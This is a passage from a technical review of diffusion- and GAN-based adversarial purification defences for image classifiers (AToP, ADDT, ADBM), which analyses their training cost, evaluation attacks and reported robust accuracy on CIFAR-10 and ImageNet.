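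AToP does better with repeated masking, where robust accuracy rose from 34% to 52% of clean accuracy. The training does seem to have made that system more resistant, though it remained far less robust than with noise and masking. A control experiment also supports training on attacks. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the purifier with the same combined loss, training on clean images gave the best clean accuracy, and training on attacked images gave the best robust accuracy. But they describe their ablation attacks as using BPDA, so the size of the gain in robust accuracy is uncertain.

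The results with repeated masking also suggest how much accuracy under BPDA had overstated robustness. The trained purifier scored 72.07% under the BPDA version of PGD and 41.60% under PGD+EOT. The two attacks had different limits, but the score was lower under PGD+EOT even though its changes could have an ℓ2 length of at most 1, compared with up to 1.74 for the BPDA attack.

Even 20 steps were probably too few. For masking and repeated masking, the trained purifiers lost about 5 points between 10 and 20 steps, so the attack had not levelled off. Lee and Kim used 200 steps. PGD+EOT was also run only for ℓ2 attacks, so the 72.85% and 76.37% for ℓ∞ attacks were not tested with it.

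Later papers have mostly copied those two numbers. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) and *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) both list them under AutoAttack and leave AToP's entry for PGD blank. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) repeats the 72.85% but omits AToP from its comparison under PGD+EOT. In their follow-up on diffusion models, Lin and colleagues argue for judging a defence by the worse of its two scores, but their PGD+EOT results don't include AToP either. Nobody seems to have independently tested AToP with gradients through the whole system.

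Other purifiers give a rough idea of how AToP might score in such a test. In *Divide and Conquer*'s results for WideResNet-70-16, five purifiers score 13 to 30 points lower under PGD+EOT than under AutoAttack. A drop that large would reduce AToP's 76.37% to between about 46% and 63%, below the robust classifiers in the same comparison, which score about 66% or more under either attack. AToP's drop could be smaller because its GAN reconstructs an image in one pass, so AutoAttack's gradients should work better against it than against a long denoising chain.

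### The cost of using a diffusion model

Lin and colleagues first tried to fine-tune a diffusion model in this way. It took 144 minutes for 1,000 images (8.6 seconds per image), while the GAN took 62 seconds (0.06 seconds per image) under the same settings.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, one pass over them would take 120 hours with the diffusion model and 52 minutes with the GAN. Ten passes would take 50 days with the diffusion model and under nine hours with the GAN.

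AToP takes more compute than ordinary diffusion training because of its classification loss. In ordinary training, the network only has to predict the noise at one random step, so each image needs one forward and one backward pass. In AToP, the classifier needs a finished image, so the trainer has to run the whole denoising chain and then backpropagate through it.

Suppose one denoising step turns x_t into x_{t−1} = h_t(x_t; θ), and the chain begins at step T and ends with the purified image x_0. The gradient of the classification loss with respect to the diffusion model's weights is then:

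$$\frac{dL_{\text{cls}}}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L_{\text{cls}}}{\partial x_0}\left(\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_s}\right)\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial \theta}$$

The sum has one term per step because every step uses the same weights. The product in each term propagates the effect of a change at step t through the remaining steps, down to step 1. Backpropagation computes all the terms in one backward pass, but that pass must go through every step.

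With 100 denoising steps, one sweep takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes through the network. Training against an FGSM attack on the whole system takes one sweep to find the attack and another to update the weights, or 200 passes in each direction. A one-pass GAN needs only two in each direction. Lin and colleagues don't state how many denoising steps they timed, but a 100-fold difference in passes would account for most of the 139-fold difference in time, and a larger network could explain the rest.

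A stronger training attack would multiply the training time again. Seven-step PGD needs eight sweeps per image instead of two, so if the 144 minutes included an FGSM attack through the chain, one pass over CIFAR-10 would take about 480 hours. Averaging each attack gradient over 20 noise draws would raise the total to 141 sweeps per image, and a single pass would take almost a year.

Memory use also grows with the length of the chain. The purifier in *Divide and Conquer* calls its network twice per step, so it must store 2T complete computation graphs. Gradient checkpointing would reduce memory use but make training even slower.

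Testing times give a sense of how much computation these attacks need. In their follow-up paper, Lin and colleagues needed about 13.8 hours on a machine with four graphics cards to run one type of attack on 512 images. At that rate, attacking every CIFAR-10 training image once would occupy a single card for more than seven months. In *Keep It Real*, a successful attack through an entire diffusion purifier started from 64 images and ran for two days on two larger cards. Attacks used for training can be much weaker, but ME-Net's results show the risk of making them too weak.

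A shorter chain would help considerably. *ADBM* reports that with DiffPure's usual random sampler, cutting the denoising steps from 100 to five lowered clean accuracy from 90.49% to 68.75%. With the DDIM sampler, the same cut lowered clean accuracy only from 93.50% to 92.38% and hardly changed robust accuracy. If Lin and colleagues' timing was for roughly 100 steps, a five-step chain would cut one pass over CIFAR-10 from 120 hours to about six. AToP on a diffusion model would then be practical on one graphics card, at least with one-step attacks. ADDT, ADBM and AGDM instead avoid backpropagating through the full chain by changing what they train.

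## Adding attack perturbations to diffusion training: ADDT

Adversarial denoising diffusion training (ADDT) trains a diffusion model against attacks without running the whole denoising chain, which is what made AToP so slow with a diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy from 48.93% to 55.76% under a strong PGD+EOT attack, but on ImageNet it made almost no difference. When the attacker also knows the purifier's noise in advance, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises much more, from 22.76% to 51.63%. ADDT seems mainly to teach the diffusion model to remove perturbations that its random noise had kept the attacker from finding.

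### Attacks that know the noise

Yiming Liu, Kezhao Liu and colleagues introduced ADDT in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. They suspected that diffusion purifiers resist attacks mostly because their noise is unpredictable, and that the purifiers are rather poor at removing perturbations.

Robustness can come from removal or from randomness. With robustness from removal, purification cancels the effect of the attacker's change even if the attacker knows the noise. With robustness from randomness, almost every noise draw has a harmful change, but that change differs between draws, so an attacker who has to choose before the draw can't find one that works for most of them.

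To separate the two, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the exact noise values the purifier would use in the test. They call this the deterministic white-box setting, because the purifier then behaves like an ordinary network with no randomness. They compared two samplers, DDPM and DDIM, on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ limit. Both add noise to the image at the start, but only DDPM adds fresh noise at each denoising step. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

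| What the attacker knows | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|
| No noise values | 47.27 | 42.19 |
| Noise added to the image at the start | 45.41 | 4.98 |
| Noise added while denoising | 35.25 | 42.19 |
| All noise values | 16.80 | 4.98 |

(A chart in the same paper shows 38.00 instead of 35.25.)

DDIM loses nearly all its robustness in the second row, while DDPM does not. The usual explanation, that the noise added at the start washes out the attack, can't fully account for this, because under it the two purifiers should do about equally well. At step 100, the noising formula turns an attacked image x + δ into roughly 0.95x + 0.95δ + 0.32ε. An attacker who knows ε can treat the last term as a constant, so 95% of the perturbation reaches the denoiser with no unknown noise to mask it. DDPM still has its later noise in that row, and it loses most of its robustness only when the attacker knows that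 noise as well.

Yuezhang and Wei found the same order in their fixed-noise tests, with 23.7% for DDPM and 10.9% for DDIM. On ImageNet, fixing the noise lowered robust accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%. They used BPDA there, so the true figure may well be lower. They also found that attacks computed for one noise draw did little damage under another. The purifier kept 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, not far below its 86% on clean images, and attacks for different draws had a correlation of only 0.08.

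Liu and colleagues plotted the classifier's loss, averaged over 128 images, and found that it rose steeply in the direction of the known-noise attack but stayed much flatter in the direction of PGD+EOT. In an adversarially trained classifier, the loss tends to stay flat even in the direction of an attack. Averaging over more noise draws brought PGD+EOT closer to the known-noise attack, but the improvement levelled off.

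They also limited the purifier to 128 known noise settings and averaged the attack over all of them. The loss rose less than it did with a single known setting, and they take this as evidence against a direction of weakness shared by all noise draws. That conclusion seems too strong. PGD+EOT still cuts DDPM's accuracy from 85.94% to 47.27%, so many images must have a perturbation that works for a large share of the draws. *DiffHammer* showed that an averaged gradient can also miss such perturbations.

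### What a known-noise score measures

In practice, an attacker would need the seed or internal state of the purifier's random number generator to know the noise, and a careful defender can keep those secret. The test is still useful because it limits robust accuracy from below. Let c(δ, ξ) be 1 if the system classifies an image correctly under perturbation δ and noise ξ, and 0 otherwise. Then:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} c(\delta,\xi)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[c(\delta,\xi)\big]$$

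The attacker chooses δ after seeing the noise on the left side and before seeing it on the right, as in the usual white-box test. Seeing the noise can't make a perfect attacker weaker, so the left side is never larger than the right.

A PGD+EOT score is an upper limit on the right-hand side. With perfect attacks, the true accuracy against a single attempt would therefore lie between the known-noise score and the PGD+EOT score. Real attacks miss some perturbations, so the measured known-noise score may be somewhat too high to be a strict lower limit. Yuezhang and Wei call the difference between the two scores the randomness residual. It is about 30 points for the DDPM purifier and about 37 for DDIM.

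A large residual leaves a lot of room for better attacks. It is also the less dependable part of the defence, because randomness protects less well against repeated attempts.

### Training on a single denoising step

Liu and colleagues wanted to flatten the loss in the directions that the known-noise attack exploits, and adversarial training does this for classifiers. ADDT applies it to the diffusion model. It starts from an already trained model and uses a standard classifier, whose weights never change, to find the attacks. One training step on a picture of a cat goes as follows:

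1. The trainer picks a random noise level t and a very small random perturbation δ.
2. The trainer adds Gaussian noise and the perturbation to the picture.
3. The diffusion model predicts the noise, and the trainer uses this prediction to jump straight to an estimate of the clean picture.
4. The classifier labels the estimate, and the trainer changes δ in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. Steps 2 to 4 run five times, with new Gaussian noise each time.
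5. The trainer adds the final perturbation and new noise to the picture, then updates the diffusion model to bring its estimate closer to the original cat.

The jump in step 3 replaces the denoising chain. If x′_t is the noisy, attacked picture and ε_θ is the diffusion model's noise prediction, the estimate is:

$$\hat{x}_0 \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\;x'_t \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\;\;\epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t)$$

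Unlike AToP, ADDT uses the classifier only to choose the perturbation, and the diffusion model's target is always the clean picture.

Each image needs six forward and six backward passes through the diffusion model, five for the attack and one for the update. The same procedure through a 100-step chain would take 600 of each. Liu and colleagues trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10 in about 12 hours on four graphics cards, whereas Lin and colleagues' timing for AToP with a diffusion model implied about 120 hours for a single epoch. The hardware differs, but clearly not by enough to explain the gap.

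A drawback of this shortcut is that the model never trains on errors that build up along the chain. *When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* followed clean and attacked images through denoising, using the same noise for both. The difference between them grew during the early steps and shrank only partly near the end. Perturbations injected early also affected the final image more than those injected later. ADDT trains each noise level separately, so its loss doesn't directly penalise this early growth.

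ADDT also samples t uniformly from the whole noise schedule, although DiffPure uses only the first tenth of it on CIFAR-10. About nine in ten updates therefore train the model at noise levels that DiffPure never uses. Some of that training may still help at the levels it does use, since the model has the same weights at every level, but concentrating on those levels might work better.

### Mixing the perturbation with noise

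Adding Gaussian noise to an attacked image x₀ + δ gives:

$$\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,(x_0+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon \;=\; \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,(\epsilon+\gamma_t\,\delta), \qquad \gamma_t=\frac{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Written this way, the perturbation is just an extra part of the noise. ADDT uses this idea but first converts δ into Gaussian-looking values ε_δ, then mixes them with ordinary noise:

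$$x'_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\Big(\sqrt{1-\lambda_t^2}\;\epsilon+\lambda_t\,\epsilon_\delta\Big)$$

λ_t sets the adversarial share. It equals 0.03 times γ_t, with a maximum of 0.3. Liu and colleagues chose 0.03 because it is about the size of a common attack (8/255 is 0.031). At step 100, where ᾱ is about 0.90, γ is 3 and λ is 0.09. The noise then consists of 0.996 times ordinary Gaussian noise plus 0.09 times the adversarial part. The two weights are chosen so that their squares sum to 1, which keeps the total noise at its usual strength.

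The training loss is the squared length of γ_t(x₀ − x̂₀). By the two formulas above, this equals the squared error in predicting the whole bracketed mixture. The diffusion model therefore still learns to predict the noise, as in its original training, but an attacker has now chosen a small part of that noise.

### Rank-based Gaussian mapping

The conversion from δ to ε_δ is called rank-based Gaussian mapping. In ADDT, δ accumulates gradients, whose sizes vary a lot between images and noise levels. The mapping keeps their order and replaces their values. It draws as many Gaussian numbers as δ has entries, gives the largest to the largest entry of δ, the second largest to the second largest entry, and so on. Here is an invented example with five pixel values:

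| Pixel value | Entry of δ | Rank, lowest first | Gaussian draw | Mapped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −0.001 | 2 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.006 | 1 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last column contains the same five numbers as the Gaussian draws, rearranged to follow the order of δ. If the ordinary noise for the first pixel value is −0.7 and λ = 0.09, the mixed noise is 0.996 × (−0.7) + 0.09 × 1.5, or about −0.56. The attack has raised the noise there, in the direction given by the gradient.

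Sorting has no useful gradient, so the trainer computes the gradient with respect to the mapped values and adds it directly to δ. This is a milder form of the shortcut used in BPDA, because it skips only the mapping and still backpropagates through the diffusion model and the classifier.

The mapped values look Gaussian only if one ignores their positions in the image, because their arrangement still carries the attack. When Liu and colleagues added ordinary Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.03 to clean images, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 95.12% to 81.54%. With mapped perturbations at the same scale, it fell to 4.47%. The researchers also arranged the values of real perturbations in the order of random noise. Training on those gave 46.98% robust accuracy, no better than the original 47.27%, so the benefit seems to depend on the arrangement.

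The mapping also helps the diffusion model keep generating realistic images. Realism is usually measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The original model had an FID of 3.20. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 3.50, ADDT to 5.19, and ADDT without the mapping to 13.61.

But the mapping doesn't seem to be necessary for robustness. The version without it was trained on ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations, found with five steps of PGD. Its robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks was 52.64% for DDPM and 50.49% for DDIM, compared with 51.46% and 46.48% with the mapping. Against ℓ2 attacks, the version with the mapping did about 1 to 1.5 points better. These differences are mostly small, but they fit adversarial training's usual bias towards the attack used in training.

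### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows percent accuracy before and after ADDT, with a standard WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. DiffPure uses a larger diffusion network than the DDPM purifier, and EDM is a newer diffusion design. Both attacks are PGD+EOT, with different numbers of steps and noise draws per step.

| Purifier | Clean | 20 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
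| DDIM, 10 denoising steps | 88.96 → 88.18 | 43.16 → 47.85 | 36.23 → 41.11 |
| DDPM | 85.94 → 85.64 | 47.27 → 51.46 | 41.02 → 46.19 |
| DiffPure | 89.26 → 89.94 | 55.96 → 62.11 | 48.93 → 55.76 |
| EDM | 86.43 → 86.33 | 62.50 → 66.41 | not reported |

The gain holds up under the stronger attack. ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy by 6.15 points against 20 attack steps and by 6.83 against 200, while clean accuracy barely changed. This is more convincing evidence of improved robustness than AToP's result, where the robust gain under PGD+EOT was about as large as the gain on clean images. Liu and colleagues tested 1,024 images, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 4-point gain for one purifier would not be conclusive, but every purifier improved. Under ℓ2 attacks with a limit of 0.5, the gains were only about 1 to 2 points.

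The improvement is smaller under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's original version for randomised defences accepted an attacked image as soon as one run gave a wrong answer, which could happen by chance, so it often stopped with a weak perturbation. Liu and colleagues corrected this by running each candidate 20 times and keeping the one with the lowest accuracy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) released the correction and the training code in *ADDT/Fixed AutoAttack*.

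Under the corrected attack, ADDT raised DiffPure's robust accuracy only from 56.25% to 58.20%. The 200-step PGD+EOT attack gives lower scores both before and after training, so the gain of almost 7 points under that attack is the better estimate of ADDT's effect. For the DDPM and DDIM purifiers, the paper lists 48.63% and 44.73% both as AutoAttack scores after ADDT and as PGD scores before ADDT. One set of numbers is probably a copying error, so those two comparisons are best left out.

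Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models in other ways to check that the gain came from the attacks and not from extra training. One control used only ordinary noise, and another chose perturbations using mean squared error instead of the classifier's loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ℓ∞ columns from the 20-step attack.

| Fine-tuning | DDPM, clean | DDPM, ℓ∞ | DDIM, clean | DDIM, ℓ∞ |
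|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.94 | 47.27 | 88.96 | 43.16 |
| Ordinary noise | 85.25 | 47.27 | 88.87 | 41.41 |
| Guided by mean squared error | 86.91 | 46.97 | 89.36 | 40.92 |
| Guided by the classifier (ADDT) | 85.64 | 51.46 | 88.18 | 47.85 |

Only the classifier-guided perturbations improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Training on perturbations that are merely hard to reconstruct slightly improved clean accuracy but not robustness.

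The purifier apparently doesn't adapt much to the particular classifier used in its training. After training with WideResNet-28-10 as the guide, the DDPM purifier had 52.54% robust accuracy with the larger WideResNet-70-16, 48.63% with a vision transformer, 48.14% with ResNet-50 and 46.09% with VGG-16, an older and simpler network. Liu and colleagues report that ADDT improved robustness with all of them, so one trained purifier can protect several classifiers.

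ADDT also makes shorter denoising chains more usable. With 20 denoising steps, the ADDT-trained DDPM purifier had 48.44% robust accuracy, slightly above the original purifier's 47.27% with 100 steps, though its clean accuracy was about 2 points lower. With only five steps, ADDT raised robust accuracy from 21.78% to 30.27%, but clean accuracy also rose by more than 10 points, so much of the robustness gain probably comes from better reconstructions.

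The highest score was 69.63%, for EDM with WideResNet-70-16, close to the 70.72% a robust classifier of the same architecture reached under AutoAttack in the *ADBM* comparison. But the EDM figure comes from the 20-step attack, and the other purifiers lost 5 to 7 points under a stronger attack. A similar loss would put EDM in the low to mid 60s, so ADDT doesn't yet match good adversarial training of the classifier at this attack limit.

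### Where the gain comes from

The deterministic white-box test shows which kind of robustness ADDT adds. The table gives robust accuracy in percent before and after training, with the 20-step attack in the middle column.

| Purifier | Attacker doesn't know the noise | Attacker knows the noise |
|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 42.19 → 46.48 | 4.98 → 17.09 |
| DDPM | 47.27 → 51.46 | 16.80 → 39.16 |
| DiffPure | 55.96 → 62.11 | 22.76 → 51.63 |
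| EDM | 62.50 → 66.41 | 13.33 → 32.94 |

ADDT raised robust accuracy by 12 to 29 points when the attacker knew the noise, but by only 4 to 6 when the attacker didn't. For DiffPure, the randomness residual fell from 33 points to about 10. ADDT made the diffusion model much better at removing perturbations, but most of the images this saved had already survived a single attempt without ADDT because the attacker couldn't predict the noise.

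This makes the trained DiffPure's score both higher and more trustworthy. Before training, its true accuracy against a single attempt could have been from roughly 23% (the known-noise score) to 49% (the 200-step score). After training, the range is roughly 52% to 56%. The lower ends may be too high, since Liu and colleagues appear to have used only 20 attack steps when the noise was known. Even so, a better attack has much less room to lower the score after training.

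EDM has the highest score in the ordinary test, 66.41%, but this falls by half when the attacker knows the noise. A better attack could therefore reduce EDM's score much further than DiffPure's.

ADDT should also help more against repeated attempts than its ordinary scores indicate, because if no perturbation works on an image under any noise draw, resubmitting that image can't work. A test with repeated submissions, like those of Kassis and colleagues, would measure this benefit.

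Liu and colleagues argue for increasing both kinds of robustness, and they tried adding more randomness to DiffPure with a corrector, an extra random adjustment during denoising. Under the 20-step attack, the results in percent were:

| System | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26 | 55.96 |
| DiffPure with corrector | 85.25 | 59.77 |
| DiffPure with ADDT | 89.94 | 62.11 |
| DiffPure with both | 85.55 | 65.23 |

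The corrector added 3.8 points, ADDT added 6.2, and together they added 9.3, so the gains look almost additive here. However, the extra randomness makes gradients noisier, which weakens an attack that averages only ten of them. The corrector's gain may therefore shrink against an attack with more draws or more steps, and the corrector also lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points. ADDT's gain has better support because it remained under the 200-step attack.

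### The small gain on ImageNet

On ImageNet, with a ResNet-101 classifier and an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, ADDT raised robust accuracy from 46.92% to 48.02% under the 20-step attack and from 35.31% to 35.83% under the 200-step attack. The test set had 1,024 images, so the second gain is about five images, well within sampling error.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ADDT needs a larger diffusion model and more data for complex images, as adversarial training of classifiers does. They also trained their ImageNet model from scratch, for only 12 passes over the dataset, before running ADDT for eight, whereas for CIFAR-10 they started from a well-established model. Eight passes over ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million images is still about four times as many training images as 50 passes over CIFAR-10, so a lack of updates can't be the whole explanation. But each ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixel values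 as a CIFAR-10 image, and a five-step attack at a random noise level probably covers far fewer of the ways an attacker could change it.

Harder classification alone doesn't seem to remove the benefit. On CIFAR-100, the DDPM purifier improved from 20.41% to 23.73% under the 20-step attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures, three purifiers gained between 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points. They started from only 5% to 19%, so the gains are proportionally similar to those on CIFAR-10.

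Another possibility is that ADDT did improve removal on ImageNet but the ordinary test hid most of the improvement, as it did on CIFAR-10. A known-noise test before and after training would settle this, but Liu and colleagues report one only for CIFAR-10. It would also need less compute than the test they ran, because with known noise the attack doesn't have to average over random draws. Their 200-step attack with 20 draws took about a week on eight graphics cards.

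## Training a diffusion model to map attacked images to clean ones: ADBM

The adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) also fine-tunes a diffusion model on attacked images, but it trains the denoising steps to remove the attack gradually. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from DiffPure's 42.2% to 47.7% at the usual ℓ∞ limit, and from 49.1% to 53.5% on average over three types of attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The best robust classifier in the same comparison, which was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, scores 23 points higher than ADBM under those attacks but far lower under the other two types. Classifiers trained against several types of attack can match or beat ADBM.

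### Why more noise doesn't solve the problem

*ADBM*, by Xiao Li, Wenxuan Sun and colleagues, starts from a mismatch in DiffPure. An ordinary diffusion model is trained on noised clean images, but as a purifier it receives noised attacked images. DiffPure relies on the noise to make the two kinds of image nearly alike.

Noise hides the attack but removes little of it. Between steps 100 and 150, the share of the attacker's change left in the noised image falls only from 95% to 89%, while the noise's standard deviation grows from 0.32 to 0.46 and hides more of the picture. The table shows the effect on DiffPure's accuracy, in percent, with five DDIM denoising steps.

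| Noising steps | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.38 | 91.21 | 91.01 | 89.84 | 89.45 | 87.89 |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.16 | 43.75 | 44.53 | 47.85 | 48.43 | 49.02 |

Adding fifty more noising steps raises robust accuracy by about 7 points but lowers clean accuracy by 4.5 points. Li and colleagues wanted to avoid this trade-off by training the diffusion model to remove the part of the attack that remains after noising.

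### Building the bridge

Let x₀ be the clean image, δ the attacker's change, and T the step to which the purifier noises the image. ADBM defines a chain of training images that starts at the noised attacked image and ends at the clean one. At each step t, it subtracts some multiple k_t of the attacker's change:

$$x_t^{\text{bridge}}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(x_0+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon-k_t\,\delta$$

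At step T, k is 0, so the chain starts from the image the purifier receives. At step 0, k is 1 and there is no noise, so only x₀ remains.

Given the bridge image at step t and the clean image, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian distribution for the bridge image at step t − 1. The mean of that Gaussian generally contains some multiple of δ. The purifier can't use such a formula because it receives only the sum x₀ + δ, not δ separately. Li and colleagues therefore choose the intermediate values of k_t so that this multiple is zero at every step.

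The algebra is simplest in terms of r_t = √ᾱ_t − k_t, the amount of δ left in the bridge image. With α_t = 1 − β_t, the condition is:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,\left(r_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,r_{t-1}\right)}{1-\alpha_t}=\frac{r_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

Since ᾱ_t = α_t ᾱ_{t−1}, this rearranges to:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;r_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}=\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;r_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

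The ratio is the same at every step. At step T, r is √ᾱ_T, because k is 0 there, and this fixes all the other values:

$$r_t=\frac{\bar\alpha_T\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}{(1-\bar\alpha_T)\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad k_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}-r_t$$

The next table shows this calculation for T = 100 with the usual noise schedule from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). The last two columns use the 0–255 scale and show what happens to a pixel value that the attacker changed by 8.

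| Step | k_t | r_t | Attack left | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (start) | 0 | 0.95 | 7.6 | 41 |
| 75 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 4.4 | 31 |
| 50 (middle) | 0.73 | 0.26 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 12 |
| 0 (end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attack shrinks faster than the noise. Halfway through denoising, about half the noise is left but only a quarter of the attack.

The diffusion model still predicts noise, as in its original training, but the target now includes what is left of the attack:

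$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left\|\,\epsilon+\frac{r_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\delta-\epsilon_\theta\!\left(x_t^{\text{bridge}},t\right)\right\|^2$$

If the prediction matches the target exactly, subtracting it from the bridge image and rescaling gives x₀. For T = 100, the factor in front of δ is 2.95 at step 100, 1.5 at step 50 and zero at the end. If δ is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary diffusion loss, so training can start from an existing diffusion model. Li and colleagues ran 30,000 updates, about a tenth of the original training.

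ADDT has a similar target, but it keeps the perturbation at about the same size relative to the image at almost every noise level. ADBM assumes that earlier denoising steps have already removed part of the perturbation. If those steps remove less than assumed, later steps receive images unlike those in training. This could happen, since *When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* found that the difference between clean and attacked images grew during early denoising.

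Drawing T at random during training might also weaken the method. Li and colleagues drew it between 100 and 200 for each update, but gave the network only t as input. By the formula above, an image at step 100 contains 95% of the attack if T is 100, 40% if T is 150 and 21% if T is 200. On CIFAR-10, the purifier always starts at step 100 with 95% of the attack, so most of the training at that step uses weaker perturbations than the purifier receives in use. Fixing T at 100 might therefore work better, but the model would then suit only one amount of noise.

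### Generating the training attacks

As in ADDT, a frozen standard classifier guides the training attacks, and the diffusion model estimates the clean image in one denoising step. The trainer draws a noise level and a noise sample and builds the bridge image. PGD then changes δ to raise the classifier's loss on the estimate, taking three steps that are each as large as the total limit of 8/255. Finally, the trainer updates the diffusion model on the resulting bridge image. Each image needs four forward and four backward passes through the diffusion model, compared with six of each in ADDT.

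The noise level and noise sample stay the same throughout an update. If they were redrawn at every PGD step, a reliable attack would have to average over many draws. Fixing them avoids that extra computation and produces a perturbation that works against the exact noisy image used in the update.

Li and colleagues tested these choices by dropping one at a time. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10.

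| Training | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1 | ℓ1 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DiffPure) | 42.2 | 60.8 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| Attack without the classifier | 44.0 | 61.4 | 44.9 | 50.1 |
| Noise level not fixed | 44.3 | 60.2 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| Noise sample not fixed | 43.7 | 60.3 | 45.6 | 49.9 |
| Full ADBM | 47.7 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 53.5 |

(The paper prints 50.2 as the average for the version without a fixed noise sample, but its three scores average 49.9.)

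Dropping any one choice removes at least three quarters of the 4.4-point gain. The three reduced versions score within about a point of DiffPure, less than the usual variation between repeated tests, so they may not have improved robustness at all. The result for the classifier agrees with ADDT's control experiment, in which only classifier-guided perturbations helped. The result for the noise sample is more surprising, because ADDT draws new noise at each attack step and still works. ADDT takes five attack steps instead of three and keeps the perturbation larger at low noise levels, which may make it less sensitive to this choice.

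### Results on CIFAR-10

The main test uses the same strong PGD+EOT attack that lowered DiffPure's score. ADBM and DiffPure both use 100 noising steps, five DDIM denoising steps and a standard WideResNet-70-16 classifier. The robust classifier has the same architecture but is tested with AutoAttack. Only the ℓ∞ attack is of a type used in training.

| System | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ2 1 | ℓ1 12 | Average under attack |
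|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 60.8 | 44.3 | 49.1 |
| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 63.3 | 49.6 | 53.5 |
| Wang, Pang and colleagues' robust classifier | 93.25 | 70.72 | 28.98 | 8.48 | 36.06 |

The gain over DiffPure is probably real. Li and colleagues ran each test three times on 512 images, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 gains of more than 5 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the ℓ2 gain of 2.5 points could be. Clean accuracy fell slightly while robust accuracy rose, so the improvement can't come from better reconstructions, as AToP's might.

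DiffPure can reach about the same robustness as ADBM by adding more noise, with no extra training. With 130 noising steps, it scored 47.85% under the same ℓ∞ attack and 89.84% on clean images. At that level of robustness, ADBM's advantage is only about 2 points of clean accuracy. Testing ADBM with 110 to 150 noising steps would show whether its gain adds to the gain from extra noise.

Training against ℓ∞ attacks did not make the purifier worse against the other two types, and the ℓ1 score rose almost as much as the ℓ∞ score. Perhaps this is because the added noise, which disrupts small perturbations of any type, still provides most of the defence. Longer or stronger training might make the purifier more specialised.

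ADBM beat DiffPure under all four ℓ2 attacks that Li and colleagues tried. Both purifiers scored lowest under PGD+EOT.

ADBM also works with a single denoising step, averaging 52.8% compared with 49.3% for DiffPure. Purifying and classifying an image then takes 0.06 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 4.4 seconds for 100 steps. The single step goes straight from the noise level at step 100 to the clean image, skipping the bridge's intermediate stages. Most of the gain may therefore come from training on attacked images at the starting noise level, and little from the gradual removal.

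It is unclear how much of the 47.7% depends on unpredictable noise. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an ordinary DDIM purifier lost nearly all its robustness when the attacker knew the noise. ADBM is trained against attacks made with knowledge of the noise, so it should do much better in such a test, but Li and colleagues did not run one.

The pattern was similar on three other datasets. The ℓ∞ limit was 4/255 for Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet at full resolution. The averages again cover ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and each comparison uses the robust classifier with the best ℓ∞ score.

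| Dataset | DiffPure, average | ADBM, average | Robust classifier, average | ADBM, ℓ∞ | Robust classifier, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
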